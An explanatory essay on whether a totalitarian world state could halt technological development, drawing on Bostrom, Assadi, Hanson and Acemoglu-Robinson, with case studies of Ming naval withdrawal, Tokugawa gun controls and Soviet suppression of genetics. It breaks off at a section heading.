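# Could a totalitarian state halt technological development, and what would follow?

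## What halting technology would mean, and why rivals matter

Governments often restrict technologies, usually one at a time and in the name of safety or public order. Political theorists and philosophers who study humanity's long-run future have asked whether a state with total control over its people could go further and stop technological development altogether, or indefinitely hold back any technology its rulers feared. Some regard this as a danger, since such a regime might keep humanity at its present level permanently. Others see a possible use, because a few inventions may turn out to be too dangerous for anyone to have. Either way, much depends on whether the state has rivals. Unless it ruled the whole Earth, it would usually have neighbours who kept any useful technology it gave up.

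A totalitarian state tries to control every part of social life, including thought, work and science. An ordinary dictatorship mostly wants its subjects to stay out of politics, and may leave engineers and shopkeepers alone. That difference matters for technology because inventions come from workshops, firms and schools, where a regime that polices only politics has little control.

A world state is a single authority able to enforce its decisions everywhere on Earth. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper Guive Assadi wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI, takes the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate violence in some territory, and removes the territorial limit. No existing body is close to being a world state. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from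 a country it believes is building a bomb, but it cannot send troops. A world state may still be hard to distinguish from a tight alliance. Assadi is unsure, for example, whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, between 1781 and 1789. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a broader term, "singleton", for any world order with a single independent agent at the top, whether or not that agent is a government.

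A world state need not be totalitarian, and every totalitarian state so far has had rivals. The subject is difficult mostly because it requires reasoning about a totalitarian world state, which nobody has observed.

### One technology or all, here or everywhere, for a time or for good

Halts to technology can differ in how many technologies they cover, where they apply and how long they last. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels although, as Assadi notes, nuclear power is generally safer. These restrictions cover one technology in some countries, and the next government can lift them. The international campaign against CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also targeted one technology but covered most of the world. There is no precedent for permanently stopping all development worldwide.

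The scope of a halt to all technology is hard to define. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) defines technology broadly, as the sum of "instrumentally useful culturally-transmissible information", including language, tractors, sorting algorithms and double-entry bookkeeping. A regime that applied this definition literally would have to stop clerks from improving their filing systems. A ban on organised research and engineering is easier to imagine, and most discussions of a total halt seem to mean something like that. Bostrom also prefers "technological development" to "progress", because a growing stock of capabilities does not by definition make life better, so a halt could be harmful or beneficial depending on what it stopped.

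The long-run effects of a halt depend mostly on how long it lasts. A temporary halt delays new capabilities and may change the order in which people acquire them, while a permanent one means people never acquire them. Some philosophers count a permanent halt as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies.

### Bostrom's conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is the best-known statement of the view that technological development can only be delayed. According to the conjecture, if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will sooner or later acquire "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

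His reason is that the choices of any one period have little effect in the long run. If funders neglect some capability for a century, research continues elsewhere, instruments improve, and general understanding deepens. Eventually somebody reaches the same capability by an indirect route, or the neglected route becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough. On this view, policy can delay or hasten a capability but cannot prevent it indefinitely.

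Bostrom conjectures that technological development will be completed if efforts to pursue it continue. This doesn't prove that no government could ever stop technology, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. A world regime that closed every laboratory would end those efforts without refuting the conjecture. Bostrom himself notes that one can accept the conjecture and still believe that development efforts will cease before the work is complete.

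Permanently suppressing one important capability while other research continued would contradict Bostrom's conjecture, although halting all technological development would not. Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with endless effort, or some important capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues. A permanent ban on one such technology would be an example of the second. The ban would also become harder to maintain over time, because each advance in the permitted sciences would probably make the forbidden technology easier to develop.

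Bostrom's conjecture covers "important basic capabilities", so a gadget that nobody ever bothers to build does not count against it. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, paraphrases the claim more broadly, as covering all capabilities that the laws of physics allow. Bostrom also does not claim that people will use everything they can make. A state could have a weapon, or know how to build one, and leave it unused indefinitely without contradicting the conjecture.

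Bostrom offers the idea as a conjecture. He supports it by pointing to the long accumulation of useful knowledge across generations, though he grants that some regions have stagnated or even regressed for extended periods. But that record comes from a world of many societies, where a technique dropped in one place could survive in another, so it is weak evidence about a world with one ruler.

### What a state would have to close

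For Bostrom's condition to fail, development efforts must "effectively cease". The philosopher Karl Popper had already described what that would take. In section 32 of *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued against the idea that scientific progress comes from a tendency in human nature by asking how one could stop progress. One could close or control the research laboratories, suppress or control the scientific journals and other means of discussion, and then do the same to congresses and conferences, universities and other schools, books, the printing press, writing and, in the end, speech. All of these are social institutions that a government can shut, and Popper's point was that progress depends on them.

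The measures on Popper's list would also harm the state that adopted them. A state that closes its laboratories gives up new medicines and weapons. If it also closes its schools, it will soon run short of people to maintain existing machines, and no government of any size can manage without writing. A ruler who wants to halt technology but keep the state functioning will therefore tend to stay near the top of the list and to control research rather than close institutions, by licensing laboratories, vetting journals and approving topics. Popper thought that such control could do a great deal of damage on its own. He held that progress depends on variety and on people's freedom to disagree with the majority, so a regime that succeeded in making everyone think alike would end progress.

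### Why a ruler might want to

Technology makes countries richer, and rulers can tax riches. A ruler who blocks it is turning down money, which calls for an explanation.

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain why a ruling elite might block innovation. An established elite has advantages over challengers that depend on the existing economy. Innovation erodes those advantages and makes the elite more likely to lose power, which they call the political replacement effect. An elite that fears this may block a change that would have enriched the country, and the elite too if it had been sure of staying in power.

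In an invented example, a country produces 100 units a year and its ruler takes a fifth, or 20. A new technology, such as railways, would raise output to 130 and the ruler's share to 26. If he blocks the railways, his position is safe. If he allows them, new towns and new fortunes appear, and he has a 40 per cent chance of losing power and receiving nothing. His expected income is then 0.6 × 26 = 15.6, which is less than 20, so he blocks the railways, and the country forgoes 30 units a year to protect his income of 20. He would allow them only if the risk of overthrow fell below about 23 per cent.

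A rival on the border that already has railways and can move its army by train changes the ruler's calculation. If he has a 50 per cent chance of being conquered without railways and a 10 per cent chance with them, blocking them is now worth 0.5 × 20 = 10. Allowing them is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 26, or about 14, because he must survive both the danger at home and the danger abroad. He therefore builds them, although he is no more enlightened and his subjects are as likely to overthrow him as before. With these numbers, he switches once the risk of conquest without railways reaches roughly 30 per cent.

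| Ruler's situation | Chance of keeping power if he blocks | Expected income | Chance of keeping power if he allows | Expected income | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure at home, no foreign threat | 100% | 20 | 60% | 15.6 | Block |
| Firmly entrenched, no foreign threat | 100% | 20 | 95% | 24.7 | Allow |
| Strong political competition at home, no foreign threat | 50% | 10 | 45% | 11.7 | Allow |
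| Insecure at home, strong rival abroad | 50% | 10 | 54% | 14.0 | Allow |

The middle rows follow another result of Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Elites who face strong competition have little hold on power left to protect, and deeply entrenched elites have little to fear, so neither group gains much by blocking new technology. Elites in between do block it, because they face few competitors but still fear losing power. Acemoglu and Robinson place the landed elites of nineteenth-century Russia and Austria-Hungary in this middle group, and contrast them with those of Britain, Germany and the United States, which industrialised.

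Removing the foreign threat would not by itself lead a world dictatorship to halt development. It would move the ruler from the bottom row of the table to one of the rows above, depending on how safe he feels at home. He would have a financial reason to let development continue if he felt secure, but a strong reason to stop it if he did not. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that totalitarian regimes are least secure when one leader has to succeed another.

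This arithmetic leaves out motives other than revenue, though some rulers have banned things because they thought them wicked. It also leaves out a government's ability to adopt some technologies and ban others. A government can often import cannons, for example, while forbidding newspapers.

### Rivals as a limit on any ban

Bostrom argues in a shorter essay, which shares the title *The Future of Humanity* with the paper that contains the conjecture, that when one country or culture adopted policies that stopped growth, development continued elsewhere. The others eventually gained enough of an advantage to invade it or force it to reform. A singleton would have no outside competitor to do this, and Bostrom adds that new surveillance and law enforcement technologies might also protect it against revolt from within.

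The advantage can be very large. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and from the political margins to a leading military position. He thinks countries that stagnated for long enough while their rivals kept growing could end up ruled by them.

Yet a state can be militarily secure without being wealthy. Assadi's example is North Korea, which has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. For a ruler who wants to suppress most technology, one or two well-chosen weapons may provide the security that would otherwise require a modern economy. External competition is a strong pressure, but a state with a good deterrent can tolerate poverty for a long time.

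Assadi's paper extends the argument from states to history as a whole. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition between actors pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he explains that he means chosen beforehand. People who live with the result may well approve of it, since competition can shape their preferences too.

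Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were also more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced, so most foragers probably would not have chosen this future. Assadi presents this as a plausible reading of the evidence, and he admits in the interview that nobody left memoirs explaining why they became farmers. If he is right, a band of foragers that outlawed agriculture on its own land would have gained very little, because the ban would have lasted only until farmers arrived.

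Assadi finds three conditions that could stop such pressure. One is a world government, which could forbid practices that bring military or economic advantage without anyone outside it profiting by ignoring the rule. But he doubts it would last. No such government has ever existed, and even one that lasted a million years would cover only a small fraction of the time the Earth can support life.

Strong multilateral coordination might also halt technological development, without a single ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved one spot along each day. They enforced the scheme themselves. States find coordination harder, partly because each hides information about its own strength and partly because none can guarantee that it will keep its promises later. Suppose two countries agree that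 one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed territory 60 to 40 and avoid fighting, but the stronger country would gain more strength from the deal and might later try to take the rest. An agreement to give up a technology has the same problem, and inspection does not always solve it. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest, held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, in which entrants had to write innocent-looking software for checking nuclear warheads. The winning program would accept an object containing very little fissile material, which would have let a country take credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

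The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage. If attack is hopeless, a community can ignore its competitors and live as it likes. The Andamanese, hunter-gatherers on islands in the Indian Ocean, may have had this safety before farming peoples could cross the sea to them. It was fragile because it depended on the poor quality of other people's ships, which the Andamanese could not control.

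If an evolutionary future is unavoidable when all three conditions are missing, its probability has a floor:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi doesn't assign probabilities to the three conditions. If, for illustration, their chances of failing to arise were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, each given that the earlier ones had failed, the floor would be about 34 per cent. To bring the floor below 5 per cent with equal chances for all three, each condition would need more than about a 63 per cent chance of arising if the earlier ones had failed. The floor assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its machines, and Assadi scales it down for the chance that it does not. It is a floor because the conditions only make choice possible, and a world government might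 exist without ever using its power to steer anything.

Rich countries keep many disadvantageous rules, and constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries without obviously being the fittest available. This seems to count against Assadi's view, but he answers that the present may be unusual. Incomes are far above subsistence, which leaves room for costly preferences, and technology changes too fast for competition to weed out the institutions that suit it badly. Both conditions could end. A halt to technology without a world government might therefore intensify competition rather than bring calm, because there would be enough time for competition to select the practices that work best with a fixed technology.

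### Hanson's worry about the cure

Assadi draws heavily on the economist Robin Hanson, who commented on the paper and whose work supplies much of its case for the power of competition. Hanson is much less comfortable than Assadi with world government as the remedy. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he recalls his earlier hope that a world government might adopt "futarchy", his scheme in which people agree on measurable goals and betting markets select the policies most likely to reach them. With the right goals, that might prevent a collapse of civilisation. But he admits he had overlooked "the most worrisome scenario", a competent world government with bad values. He also thinks a world government is fairly likely eventually, partly because people are so eager to decide their future together.

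Assadi's first condition relies on that eagerness. In *A Governance Innovation Crisis*, Hanson argues that a culture can manage its own evolution only if it has a competent way to govern itself and a goal reasonably well aligned with what helps it adapt. He writes that no such mechanism has yet been shown to work.

Assadi would agree with some of this. He lists enduring dictatorship among the ways the future could go badly, and he warns that attempts to escape competitive pressure may carry serious risks. He and Hanson disagree about which failure to fear more. On technology, Hanson's worry seems to me harder to answer, because a world state with the power to suppress a lethal invention could also suppress a vaccine, and there would be no foreign country to keep making the vaccine and show that the ban was a mistake.

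### Four questions for each case

The arguments so far are mostly deductive, and actual bans are messier. To compare them, it helps to ask what the authorities suppressed, who remained outside the ban, and how long it held. Banning a single weapon and banning a whole field of research place very different demands on a state. Those outside the ban might be foreign powers, smugglers or the state's own exempted experts. The length of a ban has to be judged against the speed of development elsewhere, because a century without technological progress was less of a disadvantage when a state's neighbours were barely advancing.

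It also matters what ended the ban. A ruler may have changed his mind, a successor may have dropped the policy, or a foreign fleet may have forced the country to give it up. If a fleet ended the ban, the case is good evidence for the force of external competition but poor evidence about a world state, because nobody can tell how long the ban would have lasted without the fleet.

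## Ming China's ocean fleets and Tokugawa Japan's guns

Ming China (1368–1644) and Tokugawa Japan (1603–1868) are the standard examples of strong states that gave up a technology they already had. Neither was totalitarian. Both punished disobedience harshly, but neither could supervise everyone's work or opinions. Local landowning gentry handled most daily government in China, and in Japan some 260 lords, the daimyo, ran their own domains. The two cases are therefore evidence of what a state with much less than total control can do when its rivals are weak or far away.

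### The Ming voyages

Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming court sent seven expeditions into the Indian Ocean under Zheng He, a palace eunuch. The first three went as far as India, and later ones reached Hormuz, Arabia and East Africa. The fleets carried soldiers and gifts, and their main purpose was to get foreign rulers to pay tribute to the emperor. According to Chinese records, the first fleet had about 27,800 men and 62 or 63 large vessels known as treasure ships. Some accounts put the total at 317 ships, but the historian Edward Dreyer thinks this counts many of them twice and prefers an estimate of about 250.

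The size of the treasure ships is disputed. The dynasty's official history, completed in 1739, makes them 447 feet long and 183 feet wide, and *Admiral Zheng He's Voyages to the West Oceans* (2014), an article for teachers, still puts them at over 400 feet. In *Zheng He* (2017), a paper that first appeared in 2005, the historian Sally Church checked the claimed length against inscriptions, first-hand accounts, shipyard treatises and excavated wrecks. According to Witt's annotated bibliography, *The Portrayal of the Treasure Fleet in Xiyang ji* (2015), she concluded that 200 to 250 feet was more likely. Several of the scholars Witt lists trace the larger dimensions to an adventure novel of 1597, in which a divine carpenter helps at the shipyard. Even at 230 feet, the ships would have been far longer than any Columbus commanded.

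The Yongle Emperor, who had started the voyages, died in 1424, and his successor suspended them at once. The next emperor sent one last fleet, which returned in 1433.

The end of the voyages was separate from the Ming "sea ban", a series of laws against private overseas trade, though people often confuse the two. The first of those laws dates from 1371, more than thirty years before Zheng He sailed. The dynasty's founder wanted to deal with Japanese pirates and domestic rebels, and he limited legal foreign trade to official tribute missions. The ban exempted the state's fleets, so when they stopped, no legal Chinese long-distance shipping remained. Smuggling flourished, and in 1567 the court gave in and licensed private trade from a port in Fujian.

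Witt writes that by the time of the novel the ban had made Chinese knowledge of the sea "merely theoretical at best". This seems too strong for Fujian, whose merchants were by then sailing to Manila every year, but it fits the state's shipyards better. According to a 1553 record from the Longjiang yard near Nanjing, which had built the treasure ships, the plans for the ships had disappeared. China lost the ability to build and run a very large ocean fleet, which only the government had ever had a reason to pay for.

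### Why the fleets stopped

Cost is the simplest explanation for the end of the Ming voyages, but it cannot be the whole one. The court ordered at least 2,868 ships between 1403 and 1419, and the tribute that came back was worth more in prestige than in revenue. Xia Yuanji, a senior minister, opposed the voyages. He also opposed the emperor's campaigns against the Mongols, and went to prison for it in 1421. But the same government was paying for those campaigns and for a new capital at Beijing, so it could have afforded fleets if it had wanted them more than other things.

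The Ming court put other needs ahead of its ocean fleets, in large part because of the threat on its northern frontier. The Mongols could reach Beijing on horseback, and in 1449 they captured an emperor in battle. Nobody at sea posed a comparable danger, so ministers had reason to move money from ships to garrisons.

Court politics explains the timing. The fleets' commanders were eunuchs who depended on the emperor's favour, and the rival civil officials regarded the voyages as a eunuch enterprise. When Yongle died, his successor released Xia from prison and took his advice. Coastal elites also had reason to welcome the end of the voyages, because the state's trading fleets competed with their own, mostly illegal, business.

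Politics determined when the voyages ended, and the frontier better explains why nobody revived them over the next two centuries. The fear of new wealth that Acemoglu and Robinson describe played at most a small part, because the officials who cancelled the fleets objected to their expense and to the faction that backed them.

The decision did the Ming little harm at first. When Portuguese ships arrived in the 1510s with better guns, Chinese builders copied the guns and the galleys, producing a many-oared warship, the centipede ship, to carry the guns. The state thus took up naval technology again once a rival appeared, although only on a coastal scale. The dynasty finally fell to rebels and to Manchu armies from the north, and treasure ships would have been of little use against either.

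### Guns in Japan's civil wars

Historians have found that handguns cruder than the matchlock were in use in Japan before 1543, the traditional date for the arrival of firearms. In the traditional account, a storm that year drove Portuguese traders to the island of Tanegashima. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a guide from Japan's ministry for transport and tourism (MLIT), says the local lord bought two matchlock muskets and had a swordsmith copy them. Some historians think the matchlock came earlier, with traders and pirates from Southeast Asia.

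Guns spread very quickly in Japan. The country had been at war with itself for decades, and a lord who refused guns would soon have faced neighbours who had them. By 1545 smiths in three towns were making matchlocks, and in 1550 one lord ordered 500. In *Tools and regalia*, a survey of firearms under the Tokugawa, Galindo García (2026) reports that gunners made up about 30 per cent of the Japanese forces that invaded Korea in the 1590s. The lord of Sendai's contingent for that war included 100 gunners. Eight years later, at the battle of Sekigahara, he fielded 1,200, nearly half of his force.

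### What the Tokugawa controlled

Tokugawa Ieyasu won at Sekigahara in 1600, took the title of shogun in 1603 and destroyed his last serious enemies in 1615. His government, the shogunate, ruled over lords who had recently fought against it and still had armies. In 1607 Ieyasu made Nagahama, already a centre of gun-making, the authorised place to make guns and powder, and required its smiths to report to the government before selling a weapon. The smiths could not travel to other provinces or share their methods.

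Orders dried up, and some of the smiths left for the port of Sakai or took up other trades. In response, Ieyasu appointed a magistrate to keep the smiths in place and paid them a stipend whether or not they made guns. Around 1625 the town had four master families and forty ordinary ones, few enough for one official to watch. From 1632 similar magistrates supervised powder and ammunition.

The shogunate also closed off foreign supply. It restricted the building of ocean-going ships, forbade Japanese to travel abroad in 1635, expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and confined the Dutch to an islet in Nagasaki harbour. Trade with the Dutch, Chinese, Koreans, Ryukyuans and Ainu continued on the government's terms. Lords had to spend alternate years in Edo, now Tokyo, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. Guards on the roads searched for guns going into the city and for hostages trying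 to leave.

Output at Sakai, the other main centre, did not simply fall. Galindo García collects the figures below from several Japanese and Western studies.

| Period | Guns made at Sakai | Controls at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1620s | about 290 a year | Nagahama licensed since 1607 |
| 1653 | 3,883 | Local bans on guns around Edo |
| 1657 | 2,483 | Guns near Edo limited to hunting and protecting crops |
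| 1660s | about 2,500 a year | Hunters near Edo need licences from 1661 |
| 1688–1704 | about 500 a year, or under 50 | Licensing and registration extended nationwide |

The last row has two numbers because Galindo García gives both and does not reconcile them. Production rose more than eightfold between the 1620s and the 1660s, when the country was at peace and gun-making required a licence. Galindo García attributes the rise to new rules that created legal demand by recognising farming and hunting as proper uses, although production peaked in 1653, before the main edict. The steepest falls followed the edicts of 1657 and the national rules of the 1680s. However, some of the lost business went to village gunsmiths who ignored the licensing system, so gun-making as a whole declined less than the official centres did.

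The most often quoted figures, those for Nagahama, are less useful. The essayist lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, treats them as government orders for single years: 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next, falling later to 35 and 250. Galindo García gives almost the same numbers as totals for 1625–1673 and 1706–1714. On that reading, the town's output rose from about eight guns a year in the first period to more than thirty in the second.

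### Perrin and his critics

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made the episode famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He argued that the Japanese stopped using firearms after 1637 and returned to the sword for more than two hundred years. He attributed this mainly to the samurai, the warrior class, who objected that guns let a peasant kill a trained swordsman and who thought swords more beautiful and honourable. Kirkus Reviews (1979) described guns in his account as "in effect abolished" without an official ban. Many readers at the time were worried about nuclear weapons, and a country that had renounced an advanced weapon was an encouraging precedent.

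Historians of Japan mostly reject this account. Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018), which adds a question mark to Perrin's title, brings together Japanese research from the 1980s onwards, much of it based on village and domain records. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns and its warriors about 200. A survey of 955 households on Shiiba mountain found 436 guns in 1745, and a later one found 586 in 1836. After a large rebellion in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back the next year. Galindo García cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation during the Tokugawa period.

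The samurai kept their guns too. Eight schools of marksmanship produced 72 scrolls of instruction between 1608 and 1621 alone. *Displaying authority* (Lauro, 2012) examines how guns also became part of the regime's ceremonies. From 1620 the shogun's New Year rites included a volley of musket fire, which suggests that the ruling class did not despise firearms.

Writers also disagree about why gun-making declined. Peter Lorge and Conrad Totman, both quoted by lupusyonderboy, attribute it to peace, which left lords with little need for new guns. Alexander Astroth answers that the shogunate deliberately ended firearm production by cutting the lords off from domestic and foreign suppliers. The Sakai figures give Astroth some support, since output stayed high for decades after the fighting ended and dropped when the rules tightened. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because peace reduced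 the lords' need for guns, while the controls, along with the hostages and the cost of travelling to Edo, made it hard for any lord to break the peace.

Firearms in Japan did largely stop developing, though Perrin was wrong that the Japanese abandoned them. The Japanese knew of the flintlock, which strikes its own spark and needs no burning cord, from 1643. A Dutch captain presented one to the shogun in 1721, but flintlocks remained gifts and curiosities. Farmers who used guns to scare boar had no use for improved ones, and lords wanted finely decorated guns for parades. Smiths did make smaller changes. MLIT's guide *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan* mentions lighter barrels and screws in the locks of guns from Kunitomo, the gunsmiths' quarter of Nagahama.

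### How the controls worked

The Tokugawa gun controls depended on a single authority. During the civil wars, a gunsmith who disliked one lord's terms could work for another, and no lord could safely reduce his own supply of guns. After 1615 the shogunate could set terms for every gunsmith, and those who moved from Nagahama to Sakai were still under its rule.

The small number of producers also helped. Making a reliable barrel took skill, and the best workshops stood close together, so the shogunate could control new military guns by watching a few dozen families and paying them to stay idle, without searching every house. Old guns were harder to control because hundreds of thousands of people had access to one, so the government settled for registration. Villages kept the records and decided who could be trusted with a gun, and one village refused to renew a man's permission because his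 neighbours thought him selfish.

Gun use was easier to restrain than gun ownership. An ordinance of 1610 made destruction the penalty for any village that used weapons in a quarrel over land or water. Enomoto also describes an informal understanding between lords and villagers in which protesters fired guns only as signals and lords did not shoot at protesters. This resembles the coordination without a world government that Assadi counts among his three conditions, except that Japan had a ruler to back it.

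The third requirement was having no rival nearby. Japan fought no major foreign war between its withdrawal from Korea in 1598 and the nineteenth century. The domain of Satsuma invaded the small Ryukyu kingdom in 1609 with the shogunate's approval, but Ryukyu was no threat to Japan. The Europeans might have been a threat, but they were months away by sail. Japan's ageing matchlocks were good enough because the only armies it might have to fight also used matchlocks.

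Even so, some people defected, meaning that they developed or made the technology in breach of a ban that others kept. The lord of Sendai sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn gunmaking, then set up a secret gun works that ran into the nineteenth century. Villagers bought unregistered "hidden guns", and one survey in the domain of Kishū led to the confiscation of 8,013 firearms. The controls survived because nobody used the extra guns to start a war. If the guns had been weapons that could destroy a city, one secret works like Sendai's would have been enough to defeat the controls.

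Japan came close to eliminating civilian guns only after 1945, when an occupying army imposed disarmament. Enomoto describes repeated collections, home searches, and rumours, some spread by the police, that the troops had special detectors. By March 1946 the authorities had taken about 396,000 military rifles and 384,000 hunting rifles.

### The arrival of foreign warships

Some Japanese saw the danger from abroad well before it arrived. In 1825 the scholar Aizawa Seishisai urged the country to adopt foreign weapons, and in 1842, the year Britain defeated China in the First Opium War, Sakuma Shōzan reported that Edo's coastal defences were poor. The shogunate did little. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy entered the bay below Edo with four warships, two of them steam-powered, and demanded that Japan open relations. He returned with a larger squadron early the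 next year and got a treaty that opened two ports.

Within months the shogunate began to rearm, repealing its ban on large ships. In 1855 it opened a naval school at Nagasaki with Dutch instructors, and by 1860 a Japanese crew, with some American help, had taken a Dutch-built steamer across the Pacific. But the shogunate was short of money, and it had to let the lords rearm too, which it had spent two centuries preventing. Chōshū, a domain in the west, bought about 7,000 modern rifles in 1865 and beat the shogunate's larger army the following year. In 1868 Chōshū and its ally Satsuma led the overthrow of the regime, less than fifteen years after Perry's first visit.

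According to lupusyonderboy, the new government took thousands of old matchlocks out of storage, fitted them with newer firing mechanisms and used them against rebellious samurai. In 1880 the army adopted a Japanese-designed rifle, and in 1905 the navy destroyed most of a Russian fleet.

The shogunate's controls on guns lasted about 250 years, and before 1853 there was little sign that it meant to abandon them. They then collapsed in about fifteen years. Japan caught up quickly partly because it had many literate people and skilled metalworkers, but also because it could buy rifles, steamships and instruction from countries that had kept developing the technology. A world state that reversed a long ban would have nobody to buy from and would have to redo the research itself.

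### Europe's many rulers

Eric Jones in *The European Miracle* (1981), Joel Mokyr in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) and Walter Scheidel in *Escape from Rome* (2019) use contrasts of this kind to argue, with different emphases, that political division helped Europe keep innovating. New ideas threaten somebody, whether a guild, a church or a king, and the threatened party asks the ruler to suppress them. This may succeed in an empire, but in Europe the innovator could cross a border, and a ruler who drove out useful people strengthened his neighbours.

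The usual example is Columbus, who took his plan to Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down. Zheng He's captains had no other emperor to ask. Galileo, under house arrest near Florence and forbidden to publish, had his last great book printed in the Dutch city of Leiden in 1638. Mokyr adds that political division alone would not have been enough. European scholars also shared Latin and wrote to one another across borders, so those in all the other states could read about a discovery made in one small state.

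Japan fits the theory well, and better than China does. While the country was divided, guns spread within a few years and armies reorganised around them. After unification, gunsmiths had no rival employers to turn to, and firearm design barely changed. Because the people and the craft were the same in both periods, this comparison avoids many of the cultural differences that make comparisons between Europe and Asia hard to judge. But peace came with unity, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown was due to the loss of rival employers and how much to the loss of customers for weapons.

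The main objection is that many places were politically divided, but few were inventive for long. India and Southeast Asia had competing states for much of their history but no industrial revolution, and Germany and Italy were more fragmented than Britain, where the Industrial Revolution began. Song China, by contrast, governed most of the Chinese population between the tenth and thirteenth centuries and was among the most inventive societies of its age. Defenders reply that the Song had powerful enemies to the north, and that division is only one of the conditions for sustained innovation. The military historian Clifford Rogers, writing about European warfare, also pairs political competition with a habit of looking for technical solutions. The defenders' reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, since sustained industrial growth began only once, and Europe then differed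 from other regions in many ways.

Political division may not make people invent more, but it makes it difficult for any one ruler to stop them. Unifying a country removes that obstacle, but doesn't give its ruler a reason to ban a technology. The Ming emperors governed far more people than any European king, yet they kept improving their guns even as their treasure ships disappeared, because they still had enemies on land.

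## The Soviet Union: genetics suppressed, the atomic bomb built

Joseph Stalin's Soviet Union came much closer to total control than Ming China or Tokugawa Japan. From the late 1920s until Stalin died in 1953, the state employed nearly every scientist, owned the laboratories and journals, and could imprison or shoot people for their opinions. It also had rivals that were richer and often better armed. It outlawed genetics in August 1948 and exploded an atomic bomb a year later.

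### Lysenko and Vavilov

Soviet genetics was strong in the 1920s. Its leading figure, Nikolai Vavilov, gathered seeds in about 50 countries for breeders to use, and American geneticists came to work in Soviet laboratories. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) reports that the government gave the field special support because it expected better harvests.

Stalin then forced the peasants into collective farms, and about 6 million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Officials wanted quick remedies, and Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, offered vernalisation, or chilling the seed of winter cereals so that farmers could sow it in spring. The effect was real, and botanists had studied it since the nineteenth century, but they had not found that it raised yields. Four senior plant scientists advised thorough testing, but the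 authorities ordered immediate use in 1931. By 1935 it was clear that the method took far too much labour and could harm germination, and Lysenko blamed enemies for the failure.

Lysenko denied that genes existed and believed that growers could "retrain" plants, which would then pass on their acquired traits. He named this doctrine Michurinism, after a famous fruit breeder who had just died and whose main ideas had nothing in common with Lysenko's. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to produce a new crop variety, while Lysenko promised one in two or three.

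During the Great Purge of 1936–38, the authorities shot 12 of the 52 full members of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences, including its president. Lysenko took over the presidency in 1938. The next year he and his ally Isai Prezent complained to the prime minister that Vavilov's public statements were anti-Soviet. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in early 1943.

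Soviet genetics survived even this. Universities and schools kept teaching it, laboratories kept working, and biologists criticised Lysenko openly until 1948.

### The session of August 1948

After the war the geneticists had allies in the party. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, who headed the science section of its Central Committee, attacked Lysenko in front of party officials, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*. Lysenko complained to Stalin and offered to resign, and Zhdanov had to write a letter of repentance.

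Borinskaya and colleagues disagree with the many people who have concluded that the geneticists nearly won. Stalin had told Lysenko in October 1947 that Michurin's was the only scientific approach to biology. Stalin also needed someone to blame for another famine, which had killed about 2 million people. Lysenko was promising him a branching wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms a hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800.

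About 700 people attended the agricultural academy's session in Moscow from 31 July to 7 August 1948, where Lysenko gave a speech that Stalin had edited himself. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. In his closing remarks, translated as *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948), Lysenko announced that the Central Committee "has examined my report and approved it". Three of the eight who had defended genetics recanted immediately, four did so later, and Joseph Rapoport refused. The party expelled him, and he could not return to science for ten years.

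Within weeks, on 23 August, the minister of higher education told universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought against Michurinism. Three days later the Academy of Sciences passed a resolution that removed senior biologists, closed genetics laboratories and called for new research plans and editorial boards (reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Party Control of Science-Genetics*, 1948). Officials had textbooks and mutant strains destroyed. These were the first steps on Popper's list for stopping progress, though the Soviet state took them against only one science.

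The president of the Academy of Sciences was Sergei Vavilov, a physicist and the brother of the dead botanist Nikolai Vavilov. He endorsed Lysenko in public but wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful". In return, he could conduct the Academy's purge himself, and the Academy lost fewer people than the universities did.

### How firm the figures are

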